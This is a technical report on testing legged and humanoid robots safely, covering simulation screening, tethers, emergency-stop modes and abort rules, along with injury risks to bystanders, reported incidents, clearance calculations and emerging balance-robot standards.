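The best-documented stage is testing in simulation, before anyone switches the robot on. A policy can learn to exploit errors in one simulator's physics, and a second simulator with different errors may expose this. Teams often train in Isaac Gym because it is fast, then replay the policy in MuJoCo, which has more realistic dynamics according to *From Language to Locomotion* (2025). In *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026), actions that failed in MuJoCo were not run on the physical Unitree G1. In *Handling the Robots*, the robot soccer team B-Human requires every motion to be fully tested in simulation.

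In *Sample, Simulate, Select*, Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026) generated motions from 200 text prompts and replayed them in MuJoCo with the policy that would later run on their G1. They rejected a motion if the pelvis dropped below 25 cm, tilted more than 60 degrees, or sank more than 30 cm below its intended height for over half a second. A motion received a caution, but could still go ahead, if it started far from the standing pose or moved any joint faster than 8 radians per second. They sent a motion to the robot only if the pelvis also stayed at least 50 cm high.

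The G1 finished all 177 passing motions without falling, though the operator judged 21 of them unstable. In about 94 per cent of the possible pairings of an unstable motion with a stable one, the unstable motion had the larger simulated tilt. Two other motions had failed only the 50 cm rule. When the team tried them anyway, the robot lowered itself unsteadily and did not recover.

These checks cover posture and joint speed but not torque or contact force, so a robot that stamped its feet could pass. The workflow in *AGILE* (2026) examines the joints more closely. It runs identical scripted commands in two simulators and reports how each joint moved, so that engineers can spot dangerous behaviour before deployment. It would be sensible to also check predicted impacts against what the gears and housings can withstand, but if teams do this at all, they seem to do it without a formal standard.

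### Keeping a gait off a bouncing bridge

Screening sometimes shows that a trial should not be run. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) trained 15 policies, covering five gaits and three training set-ups, for the Unitree Go2 to cross a 13.24 m steel-and-concrete bridge that bounces about twice a second. They did not test the pace gait, in which both legs on one side move together, on the real bridge because its policies were unstable, which raised the risk that the robot would fall off and damage itself. The simulated deck stood about 1 m above the ground. A 15 kg robot that falls 1 m releases about 147 J, four times as much as when its trunk drops 0.25 m.

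The robot walked the real bridge with the other 12 policies. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen with the pace gait. The bounding gait had also scored poorly in simulation but was stable on the bridge, so a strict cut-off on simulated reward would have excluded a usable gait. Bounding also produced the highest foot forces of the gaits tested, which suggests the screening protected the robot from falls more than from wear.

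### From the hoist to the floor

The next stage is to start the motors with the robot hanging. Makers document this well. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual*, from the robot's German distributor, gives this order:

1. Hang the robot by its shoulders with its feet off the ground, and check that the limbs are not tangled.
2. Switch on, and wait about a minute until the joints produce no torque.
3. Enter damping mode, then move the joints to a neutral pose.
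4. Lower the robot until its feet touch the ground.
5. Start the walking controller and let the robot stabilise.
6. Release the hook.

The walking controller starts only after the robot's feet are on the ground. B-Human forbids lifting a robot while a learned policy is active, because the policy may make harmful movements without ground contact. Testing a suspended robot can therefore confirm that the motors turn in the right direction and the cables move freely, but it is a poor way to test a gait.

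Teams often leave a slack overhead tether attached for a robot's first steps. In *Riding the Wave* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues used a slack steel tether while a humanoid balanced and jumped on a trampoline. In *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026), a Booster K1 humanoid wore loose safety belts on a 5 m catwalk. In its Go1 manual, Unitree asks developers to use a frame and rope whenever they run their own programs, because the results are so uncertain.

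The force on a falling robot depends on how much slack the safety rope has and how far it stretches. If a 35 kg robot's legs give way and it drops 0.3 m before the rope tightens, a rope that stretches 5 cm pulls with an average force of 2.4 kN, seven times the robot's weight, compared with about 1 kN for a rope that stretches 15 cm.

Padding the floor is mostly a custom, since manufacturers rarely require it in their manuals. Robotics Center, a training website, does require rubber or foam flooring under Booster Robotics' K1 robot. Padding can also cause falls. Booster recommends rubber, concrete or tile for the K1's full-body dances and warns that the robot may fall on high-resistance surfaces such as carpet.

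Operators commonly run trials at low speed. On the bridge, the operator commanded 0.5 m/s, half the highest speed used in training. But a slow trial doesn't guarantee that a faster one will be safe. In simulation, the gaits in that study ranked differently at low and high speeds.

Some deployment guides also recommend starting with low joint stiffness, which limits how hard a joint pushes towards a wrong target. This is safer for moving a hanging robot into position than for running a policy, because low stiffness can let the robot sag. A knee that carries 40 Nm at a stiffness of 100 Nm per radian settles 0.4 radians short of its target, or 0.8 radians short at half the stiffness. The policy then has to balance a robot that behaves differently from the one it trained on. For this reason, the catwalk team kept stiffness, damping and motor limits the same in training and on the robot.

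Trials should also increase in risk gradually. Memmesheimer and Behnke ran their motions in groups of up to eight, starting with the least risky, and blended each one from and back to a standing pose. They first ran every motion with the robot attached to a gantry that would catch it if it fell. They then repeated some of the motions that had gone safely, this time without the gantry, and the robot again finished standing.

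### What a tether can hide

A tether can hold up a robot that would otherwise fall, even when its feet are on the ground and the rope looks almost idle. Suppose a 35 kg robot leans like a rigid pole, with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ankles. The rope runs from its shoulders, 1 m up, to a fixed point 0.5 m above them. For a small lean, the rope cancels the toppling effect of gravity when

T × h × (1 + h/L) = m × g × c

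where T is the rope's tension, h the height of the shoulders, L the rope's length and c the height of the centre of mass. This gives a tension of about 80 N, less than a quarter of the robot's weight. The legs still carry the rest, so an observer could easily conclude that the robot is balancing by itself.

A tether could also make a falling gait look like a clumsy walk in a recording. If the rope catches each lunge, the robot moves forward without a loud impact or visible damage. Hu and colleagues found that a policy can also learn to rely on the tether's support.

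A support can itself cause problems. *Cat-like Jumping and Landing of Legged Robots in Low-gravity* (2021) describes a robot fixed to a platform by a bearing below its centre of mass. The mount flexed so much that the robot shook, so the team had to add a springy mount to the simulation and train the policy to reduce the shaking.

A force sensor in the rope would measure how much help the robot gets, but the most convincing check is to count only unsupported runs. In *HORIZON* (2026), a trial of a Go2 with locked knees, stilts or iron weights counted as a success only if the robot balanced and kept walking without external support. *ReLoco* does the same in simulation. An upward force of 400 N, about 63 per cent of the robot's weight, initially helped the fallen humanoid stand up. The training program gradually removed this force, and the team measured success without it. Radosavovic and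 colleagues ran full-day outdoor tests for a week without a gantry and saw no falls, as quoted in *Sim-Trained Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Gets This Humanoid Robot Walking Smoothly*.

### Limits in software

Software can limit the walking speed an operator can command or the output of the motors. Limiting speed is usually safer because it leaves the policy full torque to keep the robot balanced, while a limit on the motors can reduce torque when the robot needs it.

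The trampoline humanoid's sideways ankle joint has a stiffness of about 119 Nm per radian and a torque limit of 20 Nm, so, ignoring damping, the limit cuts the commanded torque once the joint is more than about 10 degrees from its target. Suppose a 35 kg robot with the same limit stands on one foot, with its centre of mass 7 cm to the side of the ankle. Gravity tips it with a torque of 24 Nm. If the policy commands 30 Nm, the full torque would swing the robot back upright, but the limit reduces it to 20 Nm and the robot keeps tipping.

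The remedy, which Zhu and colleagues used, is to train with the same limit, so that the policy learns to step or move its arms earlier. The small quadruped in *RealAnt* (2020), a platform for learning directly on hardware, caps its motors at half their maximum torque to protect the cheap servos, so a policy that learns on the robot is trained under that cap.

Joint-angle limits can cause trouble if they stop the robot mid-stride, as HoneyBadger's did. Checking joint angles before the motors start is safer. Lenovo lists a fault code that blocks a robot's motor drivers until someone moves an out-of-range joint back into range.

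Overheating or a low battery can also make a robot fall. B-Human lists joint overheating as one reason a robot may go limp during play. UBTECH's *Precautions* recommend securing its humanoid in a frame before long standby, because a low battery can trigger an automatic shutdown and a fall.

### Stopping a machine that has to balance

An industrial arm has a fixed base and can usually stop where it is. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* recommends keeping motor power on for half a second so that the motors can brake. An axis moving at 1 m/s can then stop in 0.26 seconds and 127 mm. Mechanical brakes hold up any axis that gravity would pull down.

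A humanoid must balance even to stand still, so it falls if its motors stop working. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/ Ropes* warn users not to press the emergency stop without the protective frame and rope, because doing so would seriously damage the robot and the free warranty would not cover the damage.

In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* for its quadruped Spot, one setting cuts motor power immediately, while another makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. In *Robot Services*, the company recommends the gentler method where possible, because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop.

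| Stop | What the joints do | What must still work | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Swing freely | The switch | The robot collapses |
| Damping mode | Resist movement but hold no pose | Power, motors and their controllers | A quadruped sinks, a humanoid topples |
| Controlled sit-down | Follow a lowering movement | All of these, plus sensors and a balance controller | A quadruped lies down, a humanoid needs a chair or helper |

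Damping mode is a compromise, and how gentle it is depends on the load. A damped joint speeds up until its resistance matches the load, at a speed of

ω = τ/D

where τ is the load and D the damping. The robot-control software *rl sar* sets D to 8 and the stiffness to zero in this mode. A quadruped knee that carries 4 Nm would sink at 0.5 radians per second, but a humanoid knee that carries 40 Nm would approach 5 radians per second and fold in a fraction of a second. The G1 manual describes the robot as falling slowly in damping mode, yet it also warns that a standing G1 will lose its balance and that people should lower it by hand.

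If UBTECH's humanoid goes out of control, the operator first stiffens the joints and takes protective measures, and cuts the power only if remote stops do not work in time. Stiff joints can keep a balanced robot standing, but in simulated falls of the G1 they led to higher joint torques than damping did.

The timing of a stop also matters. B-Human warns that pressing the stop button while a robot is standing up makes it go limp at once and damage itself. An automatic stop can also come too late. Spot turns off its motors if the program controlling it is late for a regular check-in, but the time allowed between check-ins is configurable, and for one type of connection it can be as long as 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours).

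If a quadruped's sensors and balance controller still work, the best first choice is to make it sit down, with damping mode as the fallback. For a humanoid, a tether or frame makes either option much safer. Cutting the power should be the last resort, unless the danger to a person outweighs the damage to the robot.

### An example abort rule

People often decide when to stop a trial by watching the robot. The University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* guidance for its robot dog lists spasming limbs, unsteady movement and misaligned joints as warning signs. In *Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Hardware of a Modular Legged Robot*, Ha, Kim and Yamane ended one learning run after 35 rounds because their small crawling robot had started flipping itself upside down and their reset mechanism could not turn it back over.

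A falling gait can be harder to recognise because the robot keeps moving forward in a regular rhythm. Numerical triggers could help. The rule below is an example for a 15 kg quadruped on flat ground, and its thresholds are untested.

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected lunge | Trunk acceleration above 4 g, within 0.5 s of a pitch above 25 degrees or a non-foot contact | Alert the operator the first time, sit down if it recurs within 10 s |
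| Repeated non-foot contact | Three strikes by the trunk, thighs or shanks in 10 s | Sit down |
| Loss of posture | Tilt above 45 degrees | Enter damping mode |

The acceleration threshold is based on the size of the impact. A trunk that drops 0.25 m lands at 2.2 m/s. Stopping over 5 cm takes about 45 milliseconds, with an average deceleration of 5 g. Stopping over 1 cm takes 9 milliseconds, with an average of 25 g. To catch an impact that short, the program should read the sensor at least 500 times a second. If the robot lunged once a second, the rule would stop it after two drops, with a total impact energy of about 74 J.

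A stopping rule that counts repeated contacts avoids ending a trial for every scrape. In the stair tests by Ovinnikov and colleagues, the baseline policy caused 41 shank strikes spread over 33 of 50 trials, so at least 25 of those trials had only one strike. Stopping at the first contact would have ended two thirds of the trials, though the robot completed almost all of them. Detecting such contacts is harder on hardware than in simulation, where Zhu and colleagues could count any non-foot contact above 1 N. A real robot may need extra sensors or an observer with a button.

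The thresholds should come from recordings of acceptable walks by the same robot. B-Human's *Falling* reports that the team had to adjust its fall detector because learned walks often move the centre of mass outside the area around the feet, which caused false alarms. Thresholds used to score a fall are reached too late to prevent one. Zhu and colleagues counted a tilt of about 46 degrees as a fall, but at that angle a rigid, toppling robot's centre of mass has already lost 30 per cent of its height.

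A full-size humanoid should stop at the first suspected lunge, because even one fall can break it. This rule would not stop a robot that lands hard on its feet with a level trunk, so the team should also log every impact above 4 g and review the recordings before the next trial.

### Scarce repair records

Few publications give repair prices for legged robots, and only slightly more give breakage counts. The most useful record is in *ROBEL* (2019), which describes low-cost robots for learning experiments.

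| Site | Training hours | Motors bought | Motors broken | Hours per broken motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 150 | 19 | 474 |
| B | 5,000 | 40 | 10 | 500 |

The two sites had similar breakage rates, and apart from breakages the robots mostly needed their screws tightened. But the figures cover both a robot hand and a legged robot and include the development period, so they don't give a failure rate for walking.

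Other records list failures without counting them. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes worn feet, a fractured hip cover, cracked leg housings, worn plastic gears and a leg that broke during a learning experiment. The team reinforced the parts and added soft socks to the feet, which made long learning runs possible. Readers can't calculate how much these changes helped without the number of hours or falls.

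Robot manufacturers probably hold better data on damage. Unitree's Go1 has a "black box" that records the robot's state to help maintenance staff after a failure, and UBTECH doesn't allow customers to repair its humanoid themselves. Official repairs should produce an invoice and a list of parts, but researchers rarely publish these records. Without them, a team can't easily work out whether a gantry, a slower test schedule or a fall-protection policy would save more than it costs.

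## Injury risk to people near legged robots

A fall that cracks a robot's housing can also injure someone standing beside it. There is much less evidence about injuries than about hardware damage. The public record consists mostly of near misses, wrecked robots and disputed allegations, so any estimate of the danger must rely on physics.

### How a legged robot can hurt someone

The most obvious danger is the robot's weight. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report on a study group at the engineering association IEEE that used data on more than 160 humanoid models. The average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. According to the study, a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. A 66 kg robot presses down with about 650 N even when its motors are off.

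The force of the blow depends on where the person is. Suppose a humanoid of height h topples like a uniform, rigid pole that pivots at its feet. Once it leans by an angle θ, its head moves at

v = √(3gh(1 − cos θ))

where g is gravitational acceleration. If the robot is 1.3 m tall, its head hits an adult standing 0.5 m away at chest height and at about 1.7 m/s. A child 0.9 m tall who stands 0.9 m away takes the blow on the head at about 3.3 m/s. The robot's head reaches the floor at 6.2 m/s, faster than an object dropped from the same height, so a person who is lying down is in the most danger. Anyone the robot knocks over may also hit the floor.

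Limbs can strike people too, especially when a robot moves them quickly to regain its balance. The top joint speed of ANYmal's fastest policy was 12 radians per second, which moves the end of a 0.3 m limb segment at 3.6 m/s. A person who reaches out to catch a stumbling robot puts their hands and face within reach of its limbs.

Joints can also crush fingers. A joint that produces 40 Nm squeezes a finger 5 cm from its axis with 800 N. The risk is highest when people handle a robot with its motors on, such as when they lower a G1 by hand in damping mode.

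*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The events include 18 falls onto a person, 15 strikes by an arm or torso, 12 cases of crushing or pinching during a handover, and 10 contacts with a swinging leg. These figures count events, not injuries, and calculating an accident rate would also require the number of hours that people and robots spent together.

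Some other dangers are inferred from how the machines work. A leg joint could trap a finger, and a hard fall could damage a battery and start a fire. The incidents below document neither, but they do include a robot that lost part of a leg and another that threw sparks.

### Incidents and near misses

On 22 October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X humanoid failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) mentions no injuries and gives no cause, and Unitree did not reply to the newspaper's questions. Social media users suggested better motion software and a stiffer structure. The software or the structure could have caused the accident, so it is not evidence against learned policies in particular.

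Two months earlier, a humanoid practising for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing sprinted past the finish line and hit a padded wall. It stumbled backwards and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes the crash from online video. The news site Futurism could not independently confirm the footage, but recordings from several angles suggest it is real. In another training video, a Unitree robot also failed to slow down after the finish and hit an electrical box.

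Landymore does not identify a technical cause for either crash. Both robots were still upright when they ran out of room, so the immediate problem was that they did not stop in time. The padded wall stopped the first robot, but it then fell back towards the track, so people behind a robot need as much protection as those in front of it.

In a near miss during Anthropic's Project Fetch in 2025, a team using Claude told a robot dog to walk forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 m away. According to Ilie and colleagues, an organizer grabbed the robot and powered it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone. The robot had not fallen and was following its instructions. Claude had written most of the program, and the researchers blame the team's arithmetic for the mistake. Grabbing the robot worked with a small quadruped but would be a dangerous way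 to stop a 66 kg humanoid.

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics refers to demonstrations in which robots bump into or strike people, and accuses the companies involved of neglecting safety. It does not identify any specific incident, and Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, competes with some of these companies.

None of these reports confirms an injury. This is weak evidence about how often people get hurt, because an accident in a private laboratory or factory may never reach the press.

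The most serious allegations come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

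The complaint, as reported by Futurism, alleges that Gruendel had warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. In one alleged incident, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the steel door. The excerpts from the complaint do not attribute the punch to a learned policy.

Figure's spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court, according to Notebookcheck. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that none of the claims had been tested at trial by early December 2026.

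### How much room to leave

A simple calculation gives the minimum distance between a robot and a bystander:

clearance = v × t + h

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before a stop takes effect and h is the robot's height. A robot 1.3 m tall, moving at 3 m/s with a delay of 0.5 seconds, travels 1.5 m and can then reach another 1.3 m by falling forward. The minimum distance is therefore 2.8 m, before any safety margin.

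This assumes that the robot topples on the spot once the delay is over. A real robot would keep some of its forward speed and could slide. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot that lands at 3 m/s slides about 0.9 m. The table also covers the case where a bystander walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s during the delay.

| Situation for a 1.3 m robot | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.3 m |
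| 1 m/s, 0.5 s delay | 1.8 m |
| 3 m/s, 0.5 s delay | 2.8 m |
| 3 m/s, 0.5 s delay, then a slide | 3.7 m |
| The same, with a person walking towards it | 4.5 m |
| 3 m/s, 1.5 s delay, no slide | 5.8 m |

Half a second is optimistic if an operator has to notice the problem, decide to act and press a button. A delay of 1.5 seconds may be more realistic, and the extra second adds more distance than the slide and the person's approach combined.

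Sprinting robots need far more room. At 10 m/s, the same robot covers 5 m during a half-second delay and could then slide about 10 m, so the minimum is more than 16 m. Outstretched arms extend its reach, and broken parts can fly further than the robot. The clear space should extend in every direction, since a robot can turn or rebound before it lands.

### Why cutting the power can create a hazard

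Cutting the power makes many industrial machines safer, but it makes a balancing robot fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap" in its subtitle.

Agility added a safety controller outside its Digit robot, and when communication with the controller failed, the robot fell. Agility acknowledges that this created new risks. It later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting its power. Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

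A controlled stop works well when the radio link is lost or an operator presses the button. But it may not work after a motor, a sensor or the balance controller fails, and those failures are the most likely to make someone press the emergency stop.

It is harder to prove that a legged robot will stay upright when it stops than to prove that a switch will cut its power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller provides functions at performance level d of the machinery standard ISO 13849, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This level applies to the safety functions and does not certify that the robot will keep its balance.

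Operating experience alone would take a very long time to show that balance is equally reliable. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if none of those hours had included a dangerous loss of balance, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence, which is 46 times the limit for level d. A manufacturer would also need evidence from the design, simulation and tests with deliberate faults.

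### Standards for robots that balance

Prather and Keller warn that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. For example, the rules for collaborative robots, which work close to people, limit the force of any contact, mainly by restricting how the robot moves. But a humanoid that tips over can still hurt someone with its weight, even if its motors are limited and it was never supposed to touch that person.

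*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) explains that predicting the force of even an ordinary collision requires accounting for the robot's mechanical properties, its controller and how the contact develops. Injury also depends on the person's tissue. The reliability of a safety limit based on such a prediction therefore depends on the accuracy of the contact and injury models used.

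The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO uses this term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These can be quadrupeds, bipeds or robots that balance on wheels.

The standard is not finished. It was still a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. A committee draft normally has to pass at least one more vote before publication. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun on 9 January 2026, to adopt the standard as a European standard.

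The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a stage show like the one in Hangzhou. It also excludes household robots and any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. For non-industrial robots, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. ISO plans a separate second part on installing balancing robots in particular workplaces.

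Manufacturers cannot simply use ISO's draft for other industrial mobile robots in the meantime, because that draft explicitly excludes machines with actively controlled stability.

Agility proposed the new standard and is helping to write both it and a US technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108. The company has practical experience of the problem but also a commercial interest in rules its own robots can meet. Prather and Keller want ISO to set safety thresholds, ASTM to develop test methods and IEEE to define measures of performance. They regard stability as the most urgent gap.

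### Robots that sit down when someone approaches

Until the standards are ready, barriers are the usual protection. Agility has kept every Digit robot at customers' sites behind a barrier, which limits where the robots can work. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse could not put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot meant to work without barriers. The company aims for what it calls cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. Collaborative safety, by contrast, allows a person and a robot to handle the same object at the same time. Melonee Wise, who then worked at Agility, had earlier told Tech Briefs that no humanoid was cooperatively safe and listed human detection and safety responses among the unsolved problems.

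Digit 5 uses cameras and an onboard computer to detect people. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that it can then move out of the way, stop or sit down. In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. It also gives visual and audible warnings before it moves.

Lowering the robot reduces its reach and the energy of a later fall. If a 66 kg humanoid lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 m under control, a later fall releases about 260 J less. The robot is also less likely to topple if it can rest on its knees or seat without balancing.

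A robot that sits down when a person approaches has to detect them early enough to finish sitting. If a 1.63 m humanoid takes half a second to recognise someone and two seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m before it is seated. To keep the person more than its own height away until then, the robot must detect them at least 5.4 m away. A person who comes around a corner 2 m away can reach the robot in 1.3 seconds, while it is still sitting down.

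Detection can also fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* lists lost sensor coverage, wrong predictions of human movement and delayed feedback among the causes. It also warns that people may come too close when they cannot tell what mode a robot is in. For example, someone might assume a seated robot is switched off and be standing over it when it gets up.

Agility is working with FORT Robotics to provide a hand-held stop control and systems that extend safety monitoring beyond the Digit robot's own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Sensors mounted around a warehouse could help with blind corners, but a stop control depends on someone noticing the danger in time. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so it has no record yet of working among customers' staff.

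Sitting down offers no protection if a motor fails or the robot is already falling. A policy with a falling gait would be especially hard to stop this way, because the robot is lunging for part of every cycle and cannot sit down stably from that position. The robot could also drop its load. Digit 5 can lift about 23 kg, and that much weight releases about 220 J when it falls 1 m, slightly more than a 35 kg humanoid releases when it falls over.

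According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. Wheels may therefore be the simplest safety measure for jobs on flat floors, provided the robot does not have to balance on them.

Padding like that tested by Wang and colleagues needs no detector, but they measured only how well it protected the robot. The padding might soften a blow to a bystander, but it would not reduce the weight on someone trapped under the robot.
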